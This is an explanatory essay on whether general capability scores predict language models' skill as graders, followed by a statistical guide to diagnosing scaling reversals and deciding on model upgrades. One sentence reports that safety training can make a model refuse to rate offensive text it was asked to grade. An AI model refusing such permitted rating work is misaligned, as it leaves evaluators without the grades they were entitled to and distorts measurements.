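The best score that a small model can reach has risen much faster on some tasks than on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 versions of language models, dating from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it changed as follows:

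| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge | 15% | 52% |

A small recent model can come close to the best scores in mathematics, but larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge. If an index averaged these two benchmarks, a small model with excellent mathematics could tie with a larger one that knew much more. The larger model would probably be the better judge of factual errors in an essay about medieval trade.

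Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a limit estimated from one period's models held for the next period's, using training compute in place of size. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the old limit was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, new models kept exceeding the old limit. When they combined the benchmarks into components, the first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. A skill that depends on either of the other two might not improve with more training compute.

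All six benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so we can't tell from the study which pattern grading follows. The limits also describe the best models of each size, and the model a user picks may not be one of them. A typical 13-billion-parameter model would score below 94% in mathematics.

### One judge on 20 datasets

JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of human-judgment datasets assembled by Bavaresco and colleagues, provides the best evidence that judging ability varies by task. On categorical verdicts, such as yes or no, GPT-4o's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.84 on one dataset about how well responses follow instructions and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations, where single human raters scored 0.27. Any general score for GPT-4o would be the same for both datasets, so it could not predict this difference.

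Even within one type of task, a model's agreement with human ratings on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its agreement on another. GPT-4o's ratings of Chinese–English translations had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings on a 2020 dataset and 0.17 on a 2023 one. For English–German, the figures were 0.63 and 0.22.

The model with the highest average often did not score best on a particular dataset. Bavaresco and colleagues give detailed results for six models that almost always produced a valid reply. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on graded judgments and tied for the highest average kappa, but it came first or tied for first on only 18 of the 32 sets of judgments. On one test of whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 0.34, while the much weaker Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.55.

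These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on many of the datasets. Some of the low scores may also come from post-training, since safety training can make a model refuse to rate offensive text or explain itself instead of giving a verdict. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid replies with random ones, which lowers agreement. The possible influence of post-training is a reason not to rely on a general score, because a developer can change how a model handles medical or offensive material without affecting its results in mathematics.

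*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. Models from seven providers scored the same texts for several qualities. For sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), the first component explained 85% of the variation, which by the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.83 between any two models. Across all the qualities, it averaged 60%, which implies about 0.53. Two models can therefore be nearly interchangeable for one kind of judgment and give quite different results for another. The study measured agreement only between models, not with people, so it doesn't show which models were right.

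### Perplexity as a limit on AI

General capability scores may soon help set limits on AI development, as well as guide companies in choosing a judge. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, and to have safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The limits could be based partly on perplexity and partly on other things, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

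Perplexity is another way of writing the prediction loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

Perplexity is a useful yardstick because it gives one number for any model that assigns probabilities to text and, like the loss, falls smoothly as training compute grows. But narrow skills hardly affect it either. Suppose one token in a million is a relevance grade, and a new model doubles the probability it gives to the correct grade, from 40% to 80%. The loss falls by 0.69 / 1,000,000, and the perplexity by about 0.00007%.

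The result also depends on which text the model has to predict. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At a given perplexity, the RedPajama models did better on the test when perplexity was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. An agreement between labs would have to specify the text, and the choice could favour some labs over others.

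Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and now works at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity doesn't measure many of the things that make a model capable, and that a lab could manipulate it fairly easily. A limit would also encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers and can improve its abilities without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

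Despite these objections, perplexity could still serve as a rough limit on overall capability, since such a limit doesn't need to predict how well a model grades essays. The objections are more serious if a regulator treats two models with equal perplexity as equally safe, because the models could differ in the judgments that safety depends on, such as whether a request is dangerous.

Benchmark averages avoid some of these problems, but they are biased because most benchmarks need answers that a program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, general scores will overstate progress in judgment by more each year. The rapid gains of small models in mathematics fit this view, but judgment can improve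 too, as it did steadily with size among the GPT-5 judges.

Epoch AI proposes testing how far general ability carries over by giving models an unusual benchmark they haven't seen in training and checking whether their scores correlate with the general factor. Essays or search results with unpublished human grades would work well if enough models took the test. Even a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant less than half the time with 14 models, and about four times in five with 30.

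## How to read a result that does not rise with size or version

General scores don't show which model is better at a particular grading task, so an evaluator has to test models on the task itself. Often the results will stay flat or rise and fall unevenly as models get larger or newer. Five checks can narrow down the cause. Whether to replace the model is a separate decision, because switching can be costly even when the new model judges better.

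### Look at the outputs

The evaluator should start by counting replies with no usable grade and tabulating how often each model gives each grade. These counts show whether a low score comes from formatting or from a judge that gives everything the same grade.

An evaluator should check the distribution of a judge's scores as well as count unusable replies. When Zhang and Yang checked 252 replies from Mistral Small 3.2, all had a readable score and an ordinary length, but the model gave nearly every proposal the same score. They consider it a warning sign when one grade makes up more than half of a judge's scores. But human assessors gave more than half of the passages in the 2019 TREC collection a 0, so the evaluator should compare the judge's distribution with the human one.

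The same table shows whether the task is too hard or too easy. If every model scores near chance or every model scores near perfect, the evaluator needs different items before drawing any conclusion about size.

### Compare the models on the same items

The next step is to give every model the same items and use the paired standard error to calculate a confidence interval for each gap in scores. The choice of items could explain the reversal if the interval includes zero, but is an unlikely cause if the interval excludes zero after a correction for the number of comparisons.

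Neighbouring models are often too similar for this test to tell apart. Yang and colleagues tested 18 gaps between adjacent sizes or releases, and only two remained significant after correction.

### Test the trend

A claim about scaling needs evidence from several model families and from models that differ at least tenfold in size. Takemoto's results for moral dilemmas imply that a model often outperforms one twice its size.

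Requiring a rise at every step is too strict. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models choose an outcome more often as it improves over seven steps. A curve rising from 10% to 90% fails the strict test if it dips once from 50% to 48%, so the paper also measures the overall trend.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for such a trend. Suppose four families have these invented scores:

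| Family | 2 billion parameters | 10 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 59 | 58 |
| B | 57 | 54 | 60 |
| C | 52 | 63 | 66 |
| D | 55 | 61 | 68 |

Families A and B each have a dip. The test compares every pair of models of different sizes, including pairs from different families. The larger model scores higher in 41 of the 48 pairs and lower in 7, so

S = 41 − 7 = 34

If size made no difference, S would average zero with a standard deviation of 13.7, and a value of 34 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. The dips are therefore compatible with a clear upward trend.

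The test assumes that the evaluator fixed the order in advance, which for releases means by date. It also assumes that the scores are independent, but models in one family share training data and methods. Page's test allows for this by ranking the sizes within each family, and here it gives a p-value of 0.025. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) applied both tests to ratings by six models and found the same pattern with each test.

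Neither test can show much from one family, since three models can easily fall in rising order by chance. Both can also miss a U-shaped curve, because the fall and the rise cancel out. To estimate how much size helps, the evaluator has to fit a line. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this for 41 open models on a test of tracking other people's mistaken beliefs. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, although the best model was only about half the size of the largest.

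### Refit the prompt and the threshold

A prompt developed for one model can put another at a disadvantage. To rule this out, the evaluator sets aside some labelled items, tries the same number of prompts with each model, and picks each model's best prompt and cut-offs on those items. The evaluator then scores the models on the remaining items, because reusing the first set would favour prompts and cut-offs that did well on it by chance.

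A model's score can depend heavily on how it gives its verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 37% when it wrote its verdicts as text, and one with 8 billion scored 89%. When the researchers trained a small classifier to read the verdicts from each model's internal activity, the scores were 80% and 91%. Most of the original gap therefore wasn't due to information missing from the smaller model, although the classifier may have learned part of the task itself.

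Adjusting the scores has limits. Zhang and Yang's adjustment typically removed more than three-quarters of the shift in Qwen's average score when fitted on at least 40 proposals. But even an adjustment fitted on all 220 proposals in the larger pool explained less than 8% of the differences in how far individual scores moved. The newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant could not have corrected its scores.

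### Use a second metric and control for length

A reversal in exact match but not in correlation suggests that only the threshold has moved, so the evaluator should report both.

Length can also distort scores. Long answers have an advantage under rubrics like *MoReBench*'s, and a judge may give long essays higher grades than people do. Comparing texts of similar length is safer than dividing the score by length. When Zhang and Yang shortened the proposals, the gap between the two Gemma versions stayed the same, so length probably didn't cause it.

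### What each verdict permits

| Verdict | Evidence | Claim about the model | Claim about scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The interval for the gap includes zero | These items can't show which model is better | None from this gap |
| Floor or ceiling | All models are near chance or near perfect | The task is too hard or too easy to separate them | None until the evaluator tries other items |
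| Shifted threshold | Ranking holds up, and new cut-offs restore agreement | It grades more strictly or leniently | Raw agreement is a poor measure of how skill changes |
| Prompt misfit | A new prompt restores performance on fresh items | It does worse with the old prompt | The decline applies only to the old prompt |
| Persistent reversal | The gap survives every check | It is worse at this task in every set-up tried | An exception if in one family; evidence of inverse scaling if the trend falls across several |

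If a larger or newer model persistently scores worse than a smaller or older one, a user has good reason to prefer the smaller or older model. The result doesn't prove that the larger or newer model has lost an ability, since an untested prompt might still restore it.

More than one explanation can apply. The identical scores from Mistral Small 3.2 were partly due to a prompt that did not suit the model, because rewording it raised the scores' standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53. But the model's scores still varied at least 42% less than its predecessor's, so rewording did not solve the problem.

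### Deciding whether to replace a model

Suppose an old and a new model grade the same 1,000 items. The old one gets 780 right and the new one gets 800.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 720 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 140 |

The paired test uses only the 140 items that exactly one model got right:

z = (80 − 60) / √(80 + 60) = 1.69

The p-value is about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points, so the evidence that the new model is more accurate is suggestive but not conclusive.

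The user still has to choose a model, and the choice depends on what the errors cost. If losing a correct grade costs twice as much as gaining one is worth, the net value of the update is

80 × 1 − 60 × 2 = −40

The update is then a net loss, with a 95% interval from −75 to −5. It breaks even if a new error counts 80/60, or 1.33, times as much as a corrected one. Counting new errors twice as much might be reasonable for a published ranking, where people have already relied on the old grades. For new essays, a mistake usually matters equally whichever model makes it, so the update would be expected to add 20 correct grades per 1,000.

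A common rule accepts an update unless a test shows harm, so it accepts bad updates more often when the data are noisy. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, the user can tolerate a drop of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The common rule accepts this update 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence that the drop is within the tolerance accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

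Zhang and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance for each important type of item beforehand, testing on fresh data, and keeping the old model unless the new one passes on every type. However, this takes a lot of data. In their experiments with a public dataset of digits, the tests had too little statistical power, so the procedure kept the old model every time.

Comparing two models doesn't require a human grade for every item. If both give a passage the same grade, that passage can't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the worked case, the models must agree on the 720 items that both got right, so people need to grade at most 280. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, used this principle to build a test that needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen items. The test approved 56% of harmless updates without any labels, because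 two models that disagree on 1% of items can't differ by more than one point in accuracy. The language models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the arithmetic is the same for larger ones.

### The Reliable Change Index

Some of the 60 lost items may be ones that either model would get right on one run and wrong on the next. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's score changes between two visits, and they use the Reliable Change Index to check whether the change is larger than measurement error. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the index to language models by asking each model 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times. For each question,

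RCI = (new model's share right − old model's share right) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how consistent the two models' answers are. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, S was 0.085, so the share had to change by more than 1.96 × 0.085, or 0.167. With ten runs, that means at least two answers.

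Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points in this update, but the model reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. Comparing single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable by the index.

However, the index probably counts too many unstable questions as changed. It uses the same S for every question, and S is small partly because more than half of the questions had no variation across either model's ten runs. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their totals will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would classify each of those differences as reliable. A difference of five or more would occur only about 4% of the time. Testing each question separately would give each one a suitable threshold.

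Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question. If both versions get a question right half the time, three runs of each will go from all right to all wrong, or the reverse, about 3% of the time by chance. Smaller changes happen by chance too often in this case to be evidence of a real difference.

Repeated runs are also useful for rankings. Zhang and Yang scored the proposals again with the same versions and measured how much the top 30% changed. Turnover was only 14 percentage points higher with the update to Mistral Small 3.2 than the average from rerunning a version, so much of the instability did not come from the update.

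### Training updates to keep earlier answers

Developers can also train a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method for language models in *MUSCLE*. They fine-tuned a small add-on to the new model. When the model being trained predicted the right token, they trained it to imitate the new model, and otherwise to imitate the old one.

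On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the add-on cut negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions, a reduction of about 40%. Part of that came from higher accuracy, since the add-on also cut the new model's total errors by about a quarter. It helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. When the new model was much better, flips typically fell by only 1% to 5%.

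Later work includes *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), on image classification, and *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), which takes a broader approach. The developer declares before training which inputs an update should affect, then counts every changed decision on other inputs, including improvements. With ordinary fine-tuning for a new subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs.

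Usama and Qadir also trained the new model to match the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts. For updates that fine-tuned a small add-on, this cut unintended changes to between a seventh and a third of their previous level, but one of the two main models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy. The method suits multiple-choice answers and, presumably, fixed grades. It could not certify any update for open-ended chat, where processing the prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies. Someone who rents a commercial model can't use either method, because both require training the model.

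### When the full procedure costs too much

The full procedure may need a thousand human grades and a dozen models, so a school that marks 500 essays a year would do better to have teachers mark them all. A user choosing between two models can skip the trend test, which matters only for claims about scaling. That user can also limit trying new prompts to cases where the new model does worse.

It is worth continuing to inspect the outputs, compare both models on the same items, and count how many items cross the cut-off. Yu and colleagues advise checking the prompt against human grades at every update, and Zhang and Yang's audit of this kind takes about 200 model calls. The audit can reveal a shift but may not measure it accurately. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the 48 test proposals crossed the cut-off, but 33% did in a larger pool. Adjusting the scores using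 the 48 proposals reduced the larger pool's figure to 19%.
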